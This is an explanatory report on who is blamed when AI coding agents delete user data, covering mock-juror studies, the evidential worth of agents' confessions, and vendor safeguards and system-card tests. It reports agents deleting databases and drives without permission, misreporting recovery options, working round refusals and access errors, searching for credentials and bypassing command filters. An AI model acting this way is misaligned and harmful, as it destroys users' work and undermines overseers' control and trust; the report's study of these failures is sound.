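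Nearly two-thirds of the answers about the deletion gave the AI no fault, although it had erased a stranger's records without asking. The share that gave it some fault, 37.1%, may be a little high, because the form listed the AI as one of four possible parties and some jurors might not have thought to blame it otherwise.

Participants who blamed GenAIZ had different views of the company behind it. One gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately, since the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. This is the agent-at-fault account. Another gave GenAIZ 35% but added that it "can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to", which is close to the vendor-design account.

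Blaming an AI doesn't seem to depend much on believing it has a mind. At the end of the study, participants rated how capable the AI systems they use are of planning, controlling themselves and feeling pain or pleasure. These ratings were at most weakly related to how much fault they had assigned to the AI.

In the second round, with the AI excluded, jurors assigned the victim of the deletion 41.2% of the fault on average. A court that deducted his share would award him $58,800 of his $100,000. One juror who gave him half the fault pointed out that he managed the server, ignored two emails about backups and labels, and left the data unprotected. People on Hacker News had made the same criticism of Crane's backups.

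The path model was better at predicting which party would get more of the fault than how much each would get. When a juror's own answers included more reasons to blame one party than another, the juror assigned that party at least as much fault 84% of the time. When the reasons to blame two parties were the same, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Two jurors could therefore agree about everything Z Inc. had done and still order it to pay very different amounts.

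The participants differed from a typical jury. They lived in the United States, had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. Those who remained were probably more patient with detailed instructions than the average juror. They also decided without hearing lawyers or talking to each other.

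### Blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know who gets the AI's share of the blame when jurors can no longer assign it to the AI. They use "blame leakage" to mean the part that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the AI.

One example compares three participants who gave identical first-round answers about the leaked novel. In that scenario, an author emailed his manuscript to a friend, an editor, who uploaded it to an AI. All three gave the author 10% of the fault, the editor 35%, the AI company 40% and the AI 15%. The table shows their second-round answers and two possible standards for what should happen to the AI's 15%.

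| | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Standard: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Participant P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Participant P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Under the absolute measure, the company should take the AI's whole share, and any part that goes to someone else counts as leakage. P167's answer has no leakage, while P099's has 8 points of leakage, 2 to the author and 6 to the editor.

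The proportional measure is less strict. Without the AI, the other three shares add up to 85%, so each is divided by 0.85 to bring the total back to 100%. Leakage means that the victim or user received more than their rescaled share. P099's answer almost exactly matches the rescaled shares, so it has no proportional leakage. P033's answer has leakage by both measures, because the author and the editor each received more than the limit under either one. The company received less fault in that answer than it had when the AI shared the blame.

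Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 answers across the four scenarios. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%). It went only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. The proportional measure can't include two answers in which participants had given the AI all of the fault. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of the other 95 (27%). It went only to the victim in 10, only to the user in 13, and to both in 3.

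The 73% depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. There are good arguments for this view, since employers generally pay for their employees' negligence and manufacturers can be liable for defective products even when they weren't careless. Nguyen and colleagues use this standard without fully committing to it. The standard fits the deletion case well, because Z Inc. could easily have made GenAIZ ask first. But about a quarter of the answers that blamed an AI were about the fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, where the company had done nothing to cause the harm. In those two cases, a juror had good reason to assign the AI's share of the blame to someone else.

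The 27% is better evidence that jurors actively shift blame onto other people. The standard used here, dividing the share in proportion, is also how American courts usually treat the share of an absent or bankrupt party. Participants could see their earlier answers, so they weren't misremembering them. Some may still have simply changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no group answered twice with the AI still on the form.

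Leakage, where some of the AI's share of fault moves to people other than the company, can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the author lost $100,000. He could recover $90,000 if the company took the AI's whole share, but only $75,000 under P033's answer. If the editor had no money and each defendant paid only its own share, those amounts would fall to $55,000 and $30,000. In Elish's moral crumple zone the operator absorbs the blame, but in P033's answer some of it fell on the author, the person harmed.

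### What jurors did when they saw the money

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors change the percentages of fault they assign to help a victim when they know a rule could reduce or eliminate his award. In the third round, some participants learned only that the court deducts the victim's share and that each defendant pays its own share. The rest learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with half the fault or more. All participants could see on the screen what their percentages would mean in dollars.

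Few jurors changed the outcome. Under rules with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Together, the four rules increased the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none had a statistically reliable effect by itself.

The jurors who moved Mr V's share of the fault across a threshold didn't mention the money in their explanations. One had given him 50% of the fault for the lost data, which under the rule would have left him with nothing. In the next round this juror repeated the same reasons but announced "a small adjustment" to 49%, which raised his award to $51,000. Another cut his share from 60% to 40% without explanation. A third raised it from 33% to 50%, which eliminated his compensation.

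Only 12 of the 34 jurors who judged the deletion under the 50% rule had put Mr V's fault between 50% and 70% beforehand, so many had no reason to adjust their answers. This makes the result weaker evidence about how jurors behave when their honest answer would leave a sympathetic victim with nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely let a victim collect the full award from any company or user that had been careless with an AI, much as EU law does when several companies are liable. This would help Mr V if Mr U couldn't pay, but it wouldn't restore anything Mr V lost because jurors had shifted the AI's share of the fault onto him.

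### When the user is also the victim

Mr U ran the agent and Mr V lost the data, but Lemkin, Tassos and Grigorev each did both. For someone in their position, blame that shifts to the user reduces compensation as much as blame that shifts to the victim. By the absolute measure, the victim's share of the blame rose in 40 of the 97 answers that blamed an AI. If the victim had also been the user, the shift could have counted against him in as many as 71 of them.

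That calculation holds only if jurors would add the two shares together, and they might not. They might be gentler with a photographer who lost his own pictures than with a restaurant owner who endangered his neighbour's business, or they might be harsher because only the photographer suffered from his carelessness. The experiment can't show which, because every scenario gave the two roles to different people.

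The PocketOS case is a closer match, because the rental firms lost bookings through an agent they hadn't chosen. But unlike Mr V, they hadn't managed a server or ignored advice about backups, so jurors would have much less reason to blame them. The form also didn't let jurors assign fault to the server's provider. In the scenario, the provider had behaved well and offered free backups, whereas Railway had erased the database and its visible backups on one request. A jury that could blame Railway would probably assign less fault to everyone else.

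### Who chose the harmful method

The mock jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so they could blame one party more only by blaming another less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which people in the UK and the US instead rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it had caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

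In every version of the story, someone hacks accounts at a fictional bank. The first study gave 50 participants a version in which a user named Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to do it by hacking. Participants rated the AI 78.4 for blame and Brown 45. For causing the loss, they rated the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what.

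| Who made the choices | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and told the AI to hack the bank | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Brown chose the goal, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The middle row most resembles real deletions. Tassos, for example, asked the agent to clear a cache, and it chose a command that erased his drive. Participants blamed the AI more in the middle row's scenario, but they still gave the user an average blame score of about 50 out of 100 for a harmless request. His average was almost the same when he made no request and only told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign. Individual scores varied widely around these averages.

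In this story, the AI knowingly commits a crime by robbing a bank, whereas most agents that delete data seem to misjudge what a command will affect. People generally blame intended harm more than accidents, so they might rate an agent's blame below 74 for using a wrong folder path.

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI told Brown to generate money quickly, and Brown chose to hack the bank. His blame rose to 93.9, about 20 points more than the AI had received for the same choice. The AI received 25.9 for giving the vague instruction, about half of what Brown had received for the same instruction. By this standard, an Amazon engineer who decided to delete a live system would get more blame than Kiro would for the same decision.

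### Adding the developer to the story

In the fourth study, the story also included the company that developed the AI. When the AI chose the hacking, the investigation found that the developer hadn't done enough security testing before release. Participants gave the developer 82.2 for blame, more than the 68.5 they gave the AI. Brown scored lower than in the second study, with 36.4 instead of 49.7 for blame and 38.1 instead of 50.9 for causing the loss. Carro and Lagnado conclude that including a developer reduces how much people attribute to the user but not to the AI.

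This conclusion is less certain than it appears. Blame assigned to the AI also fell, from 73.8 to 68.5. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between it and the drop in blame assigned to Brown.

The two stories also differed in ways other than the developer. In the new one, Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. This should have made him look worse, so it strengthens the finding. But the new story left out his wish to fund a political campaign, which may have counted against him in the second study. Compared with the first study, which didn't mention the campaign either, adding the developer lowered Brown's blame by only about 9 points and his causal score by about 4.

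When Brown had told the AI to hack the bank, his blame stayed at about 87 even though the developer had known that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and had released it anyway. People may see a company's failings as a partial excuse for a user who asked for something innocent, as most users in the deletion cases did, but not for one who asked for the harm.

The fifth study gives stronger evidence that the way a story is told affects how much people blame the user. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, without adding a new wrongdoer. Brown's blame score was 28.2, well below his score in either earlier version, while the model received 69.9 and the tool 79.3. Participants could have given all three high scores, but they seem to have spread responsibility over the AI's two parts, leaving less for Brown.

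If people judge deletions in the same way, they will tend to blame the user less when an account describes the technology in detail. In his post about PocketOS, Crane described the model, the coding tool, the token, the host's API and the backups. One critic on Hacker News proposed a short headline that left only Crane to blame. Amazon's account of the Kiro outage was nearly as short, citing a user and some misconfigured permissions.

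### When nobody knows whose mistake it was

The AI in Brown's study clearly chose the crime. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that could have been either teammate's fault. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had processed loans badly, for example by discriminating against applicants. For some participants the team was a person and an AI, and for others it was two people.

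In four studies with about 300 to 600 participants each, people assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the human's partner was an AI. The researchers attribute this to a belief that an AI has less freedom to act independently, so the person must have been in charge. They did not preregister their analysis, and all four studies involved bank loans, so the effect needs testing in other settings.

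In one study, participants who imagined being the person on a team blamed themselves more when their teammate was an AI (55.6) than when it was a human (45.3), although nothing in the story showed that they had done anything wrong. Yue and Grigorev had better reasons to blame themselves, but a similar tendency may have made it easier for them to do so.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found nearly the opposite pattern, with students who could freely use ChatGPT tending to take credit for their correct answers and blame the AI for their errors. These students were judging their own real answers, whereas the people in the bank studies were imagining a mistake. Someone who has lost a client's database may therefore behave more like the students, especially if admitting fault could get them fired.

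The public faces some of the same ambiguity with the Kiro outage, because Amazon hasn't said whether an engineer approved the deletion. The bank studies suggest that people who know this little will tend to blame the engineer, and Amazon encouraged that view in its statement.

### Faulting people for how they handle an AI

People also criticise users when the AI has plainly behaved badly. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) reports interviews in which 28 people who weren't AI experts saw seven invented conversations. In each, an AI behaved badly, for example by insulting someone who was feeling low, apparently cheating in a game, or going to someone with authority over its user. In all seven cases, some participants faulted the human as well as the AI.

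One participant said, "You can always just walk away," and couldn't understand why the person kept arguing with the AI. Another said they would have switched to a different model. Participants who knew more about AI often criticised the user's prompts. Others blamed the programmer, reasoning that the AI could only do what someone had built it to do. Earlier in the interviews, 17 of the 28 participants had raised problems with how people use AI.

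In the conversation most like a deletion, an AI responds to a request for leisure by locking a worker out of non-work programs for 48 hours. Three-quarters of participants called this bad behaviour. One thought that controlling someone's computer shouldn't "be a capability in my mind", blaming the product's design more than the AI's decision. This objection applies well to an agent that can erase a whole drive. The advice to walk away works for an unpleasant conversation but not for a script that deletes 500 files a second, which a user can't stop.

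Banks recruited volunteers, few of them politically conservative, and analysed the interviews alone. The study shows that people readily find fault with a user whom an AI is mistreating, but it can't show how common this is.

Programmers seem to be strict about their own profession. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 software practitioners in August and September. Both those who used coding agents and those who didn't overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for the mistakes of the agents they use. Most respondents worked in Germany, and the researchers don't treat them as representative. The result still helps explain why people on Reddit were so hard on the developer who lost 48,218 files. Programmers who hold the developer responsible may also blame the vendor.

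It is harder for users to answer for a mistake they couldn't have recognised. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, found that users remained responsible for work they hadn't written or closely followed. It concludes that giving them final approval isn't enough to make that responsibility meaningful. GenAIZ deleted Mr V's records without asking anyone, and Brown never saw a request to approve the hacking. But Grigorev approved the command that destroyed his database because he thought it would remove only duplicates. A juror could see his approval as the decisive mistake or as a formality, and neither the mock-juror experiment nor the bank-hacking studies tested how people judge such an approval.

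## What an agent's confession is worth as evidence

The researchers in those experiments wrote out the facts for their participants. After a real deletion, the public often has little to go on except the user's posts and the explanation the agent gives when someone asks it afterwards what it did or why. Journalists often call this explanation a confession. Crane relied on one in his case against Cursor and Railway. He wrote that he wasn't speculating about how agents fail, because this was "the agent on the record, in writing". A reader quotes the line in the Hacker News thread that jeremyccrane started.

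### Five questions and five answers

Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* quotes the PocketOS agent's reply at length. The reply's best-known line is the last one in this table.

| Agent | What the user wrote | From the reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | "So you deleted our entire database without permission" during a freeze? | "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" | Tom's Hardware |
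| Gemini CLI | A request to undo the file moves | "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" | frontpage |
| Antigravity | "Did I ever give you permission to delete all the files" on the drive? | "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that" | AI Incident Database |
| OpenClaw | I asked you to wait for approval, "do you remember that?" | "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." | The Daily Star |
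| Cursor, at PocketOS | A request to explain itself | "I violated every principle I was given" | Gizmodo |

Lemkin, Tassos and Yue asked their agents accusing questions, and the agents agreed with the accusations. But Gupta hadn't accused Gemini CLI of anything. He asked it to reverse what it had done, and when it couldn't find the files, it wrote of its "gross incompetence". So an agent can confess without being accused, though the user's distress seems to make the apology stronger. Futurism reported that Antigravity's apologies became more abject when Tassos told it that he had lost everything.

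Some details in these replies don't match what happened. Replit's agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", but Lemkin had started the project only eight days earlier. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands, although it had deleted a storage volume through Railway's API, which the rule didn't strictly cover. Its reply began with "NEVER F*CKING GUESS!", apparently a quotation from its own instructions, but ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported that Cursor "swore" when Crane questioned it.

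Several outlets treated the agent's explanation as the cause of the loss. BGR did so in its headline, *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked*. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* took the PocketOS confession as a record of the agent's reasoning and concluded that the agent "wasn't hallucinating" but had followed a series of logical steps. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* was more careful and told readers to take the details with a grain of salt because some came from the chatbot itself.

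### Where the explanation comes from

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model receives the conversation so far, normally including the commands and their output, and writes a plausible continuation. It has no stored reason to look up unless the program running it kept the reasoning text the model wrote before acting.

An agent's confession can be accurate where it repeats what is in the logs. Antigravity's agent said it was looking at its logs, and it correctly reported that the command had targeted the root of the drive. But logs could not have shown that it was "horrified", or that Replit's agent had "panicked". A reader of Tom's Hardware pointed out that models learn from text that contains plenty of excuses for failure, so a common excuse will sound right.

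*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues that models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs and may give coherent but misleading reasons out of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Repeating the question may not help, because a model can describe its own abilities differently each time, even when the wording is identical, according to Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article.

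For example, Yue believed OpenClaw had lost her instruction when the program summarised the conversation, but the agent told her it remembered the instruction and had violated it. If she is right, that answer was wrong or at least misleading, because her question repeated the instruction and the agent could have "remembered" it from there.

The messages from her phone that Willison (2026) reproduces are better evidence than a later confession, because the agent wrote them while it was deleting. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option", followed by a plan to trash everything before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping "until we clear everything old". These comments are consistent with the agent working on a clean-up after it no longer had the order to wait. They don't prove that the order was gone, because an agent can also break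 instructions it still has, as Replit's did.

Demanding a confession may make an agent behave worse. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke criticises Lemkin for pressing Replit's agent until it admitted to lying and for making it write an apology. He argues that a model continues the conversation in character, so a page of admissions makes it more likely to keep acting like an incompetent assistant. He recommends correcting the mistake briefly or starting a new conversation. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

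### How well models explain themselves

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell what influenced their answers. They asked a question along with a user's suggested answer, then asked it four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the other four. The model also had to end its answer with a line naming anything it had relied on.

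When a suggestion had made a difference, nine of eleven frontier models credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for the best model.

Other research is more favourable to models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction, for example, would raise accuracy from 70% to 79%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other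 models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain information about the model that an outsider's explanations don't.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The first explanation was clear and sounded principled, and nobody could have detected the problem by reading it.

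In both experiments, the models answered short questions and explained their answers in the same response, whereas a confessing agent explains one step in a long job, usually to an upset user. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, comes a little closer to that situation. Six models matched three handwritten exam answers to their authors' ages and sexes. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, more or less naming its own bias. When it matched the answers without any hints, it had the lowest accuracy of the six, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%. This is a case study with only three texts, but it is a reason not to take a fluent admission of error as a sign of understanding.

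Training can improve self-reports. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller models on what had really changed their answers, and their scores rose to between 85% and 90%. According to *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained to explain themselves can keep track of later changes in their own behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-report can also emerge without specific training, but much later than the behaviour it describes. An agent may therefore become very good at running commands before it can explain them accurately. A future agent's confession might deserve more trust if its developer had tested how accurately it explains its own actions.

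### The rollback that worked

Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, a claim he could check and that turned out to be false. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or hadn't known about the recovery options. The agent was completely confident in a wrong answer about Replit's own product, even though the correct one was in the company's documentation. Its account of its motives, including the claim that it "panicked", deserves even less trust because nobody can check it.

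The false claim that the loss was permanent followed naturally from the agent's description of a catastrophe. That claim may be the most dangerous part of a confession for users, because those who believe it may stop looking for a backup.

Lemkin called the claim a lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a misleading output doesn't by itself show that the model prefers to mislead, much less that it has developed a strategy of deception. The paper compares this to a person reading aloud from a misleading script that someone else wrote. The agent had earlier called itself "deceptive", but that doesn't prove it either, because the agent's description of itself is also just output.

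Gupta's explanation of how Gemini CLI lost his files is much better evidence than the agent's confession, because it describes how a command behaves, which anyone with a Windows computer can test. This is true even though he wrote it with the help of AI and admitted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands involved, as a commenter on frontpage pointed out.

### What the records can settle

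In July 2026 a Cursor user reported that an agent trying to delete a temporary folder had started wiping the whole drive. The user's post, *Agent Shell*, includes the logged command, which named the right folder. The command ran for 41 seconds and returned an error, with messages listing paths all over the drive. The temporary folder was still there afterwards. The user traced the fault to a backslash just before a closing quotation mark, which made Windows misread where the path ended.

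The record suggests that the agent chose the right folder and that its command was corrupted as it was passed to Windows. If asked, the agent might well have apologised for choosing the wrong folder. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, another Cursor user blamed a similar quoting fault for the loss of about 200 gigabytes. That agent was set to run commands automatically and had decided by itself to delete a folder it had just emptied. If both users are right, Anysphere has a specific bug to fix and would learn little about it from an agent's apology.

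| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and their output | What ran, when, and on which target | Why the model chose it |
| The token and its scope | Whose access the agent used, and what that access allowed | Who should have limited it |
| Approval settings and clicks | Whether a person allowed the command or had switched off the prompts | Whether that person understood it |
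| The prompt at the time | Whether the agent still had the relevant instruction | Why the model didn't follow it |
| The confession | Little by itself, though it can suggest what to check | Cause, intention and fault |

The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. That is a useful lead, and Crane or Railway could use the account's settings to find out whether they did. But the confession doesn't help establish what the approval settings were, and Cursor's share of the fault depends on them. A confession from Kiro wouldn't establish the approval settings in Amazon's outage either.

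An agent's confession can be misleading about what the user permitted. Tassos's agent told him he had given no permission, but he had switched on Turbo mode, which let it run commands without asking. The agent's prompt may not have included that setting. The setting is much better evidence of what he had allowed than the confession is.

### Who gains from a rogue agent

The closest experiments on how confessions affect blame are about ordinary chatbot apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they explained who was responsible for a chatbot's error. It also cites earlier work in which a robot that accepted responsibility kept people's trust better than one that blamed something else. The paper leaves open what would happen if the apology blamed the company. In the confessions above, the agents blamed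 only themselves. Gemini CLI, for example, wrote about its own incompetence but didn't blame Google.

Critics of "rogue agent" stories think they shield companies from blame. Nguyen and colleagues, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), describe an earlier study based on publicised AI failures. When the story included a moral violation, people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the company, programmers or users behind it. Words such as "violated" might have the same effect. The PocketOS agent's statement that it had decided on its own to delete the volume might too, since a fifth of the explanations in Carro and Lagnado's first study mentioned the AI's autonomy.

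But people can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. In another study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. Human-like language may also matter less than critics fear, because the mock jurors' beliefs about whether AI has a mind were at most weakly related to how much they blamed it.

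The publicity can clearly hurt a vendor whose name is on the agent. The phrase "Replit goes rogue" cast blame on both the product and the company, and Masad apologised within two days. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* named Anthropic's model in the headline and compared agents to double agents who sabotage a company from the inside. Tom's Guide also named Claude in its headline, and neither headline mentioned Railway. A rogue-agent story therefore seems to harm the company that people associate with the agent and to protect the others, including a host or a customer with no separate backup. Cooper, Railway's chief executive, had good reason to prefer the phrase "rogue customer AI".

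Confessions are also useful to the person who asks for them. The PocketOS agent told Crane "you never asked me to delete anything", which was true. But nobody had accused him of asking for the deletion, and the agent didn't mention his old backups.

Many readers weren't persuaded by the agent's confession. In a FreeBSD forum thread titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one person wrote that Crane might as well say "my tarot deck confessed to me". Gizmodo's writer said that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. The deletion request, which Crane also published and Railway confirmed, was stronger evidence against Railway.

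## What vendors changed, and whether deletions became rarer

After PocketOS lost its database, Railway added a delay before API deletions. Replit and Amazon had also fixed their own products after losses, Replit by separating its databases and Amazon by making peer review mandatory. Vendors now limit what agents can do in more ways, and model developers train and test their models to avoid destroying data. These broader changes affect nearly everyone who uses a coding agent and probably make each task safer, but people reported many more incidents in 2026 than in 2025.

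### Policies, filters and sandboxes

Coding agents mostly rely on three protections, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares across six products. A policy can allow an action by one of the agent's built-in tools, such as the file editor, refuse it or require the user's approval. A filter compares the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or requires approval. A sandbox limits which files a command can reach, however the command is written.

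| Agent | Edits inside the project | Files outside the project | Built-in filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks to read, refuses to write | 120 rules | On, with a fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with a fallback |
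| GitHub Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 rules | Optional |

The fallback is an offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The table shows Claude Code's older default, from before Anthropic replaced many of its questions with an automated check.

If a policy stops an agent from deleting a file with its built-in tool, the agent can still run "rm", the standard delete command, in the shell, where the policy doesn't apply. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of the 290 reports they studied of agents misusing files. Vendors added filters to close it, but a rule against "rm" doesn't block a line of Python that deletes the same file. In the case of the script that erased 48,218 files, a filter would have received only a single command to run the script.

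A sandbox works better because it applies to the files themselves. But sandboxes also block ordinary work, such as building a project or running its tests, and users turn them off because of repeated errors. Users turn off other protections for similar reasons. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

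None of this would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which was a web request. To stop it, a sandbox would also have needed to restrict network access. Agents use the network for legitimate jobs such as downloading software, so a team usually has to list the sites it permits. PocketOS managed its web domains through Railway's API, so it might well have permitted Railway.

These protections fit the vendor-design account, because a vendor that limits what commands can reach has accepted that the model will sometimes issue the wrong ones. The fallback fits the user-negligence account better, since it makes the user responsible for exactly the commands the sandbox would have stopped.

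### Automatic reviewers

Codex now has an Auto-review feature, in which a second model checks commands that would run outside the sandbox. If it rejects one, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything similar. Claude Code's automated check works in much the same way. By using a model as the reviewer, OpenAI and Anthropic have implicitly conceded that users can't be expected to catch every dangerous command.

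A refusal helps only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release in September, describes a test that begins just after Auto-review has refused a command. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In another test, the agent met an obstacle in its working environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but 19% is still worrying because the PocketOS deletion also began with a credential that didn't work.

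OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitoring system can pause or end a task when the agent makes destructive changes that nobody requested. This could have saved much of Yue's email, since her agent deleted it gradually. To save PocketOS's database, the system would have had to stop the request before it reached Railway.

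Some users run agents without these protections. In mid-2026, several people using GPT-5.6 in Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, lost their entire home directories. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model was trying to change the setting that holds the directory's location but deleted the directory itself. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" and said it had happened in "a handful" of cases. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* identifies one user as Matt Shumer, a tech investor who lost almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer acknowledged using Full Access mode. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him to offer help.

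Although Shumer had chosen the mode, OpenAI said the deletions shouldn't happen even without a sandbox. It promised extra safeguards and documentation that steers users to safer modes. By promising both, OpenAI implied that users should choose their settings more carefully, but that choosing a risky mode doesn't make every result their fault. Tassos had made the latter argument about Turbo mode.

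### Training and testing the models

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied partly on extra instructions to stop its models overwriting people's work. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them, so it could work more independently. OpenAI tests this by giving a coding agent a task in a folder with planted changes and data that the agent must preserve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.88. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, scored 0.73.

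An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on that measure, so OpenAI also reports a combined score for completing the task correctly and preserving the data. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, so its results don't mean that agents overwrite data in a sixth of ordinary jobs.

The GPT-5.6 card also contained a clearer warning. In simulations of work inside OpenAI, the new model went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 had. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find machines with those names, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model on long coding jobs. It had therefore foreseen this general kind of harm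 before its customers lost their files.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in tests with ordinary workplace software, such as email and project management, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a destructive-action rate of 2.9%. Both models' rates were 0.0% when they also had a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to stop and ask the user. Customers get this policy by default.

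A model with zero failures in 300 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A more serious reason to doubt the scores is that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero with the confirmation policy, even though models in its family erased people's home directories. OpenAI may have tested a later version. The tests also involved office software and web browsers, whereas Shumer's agent was running shell commands with full access, so they provide little evidence about cases like his.

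OpenAI's simulation of coding work is more relevant. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off partway and had each model write the next turn, while another model imitated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the behaviour for severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Astra received 34 flags at that level or above, about one in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Many of these flags did not involve deletion. Astra was flagged more often than Sol, however, for searching for credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent found its token.

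In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra may have been more careful than it would be in real work. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where this came up for either model, the gap between their results remained. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor, so the September figures no longer describe its newest model.

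*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, strongly objects to companies drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests of mundane tasks. The objection is weaker for deletions, because most of them happen during mundane tasks. OpenAI's office tests are a poor guide to deletions mainly because they cover different mundane tasks from the ones in which deletions tend to happen.

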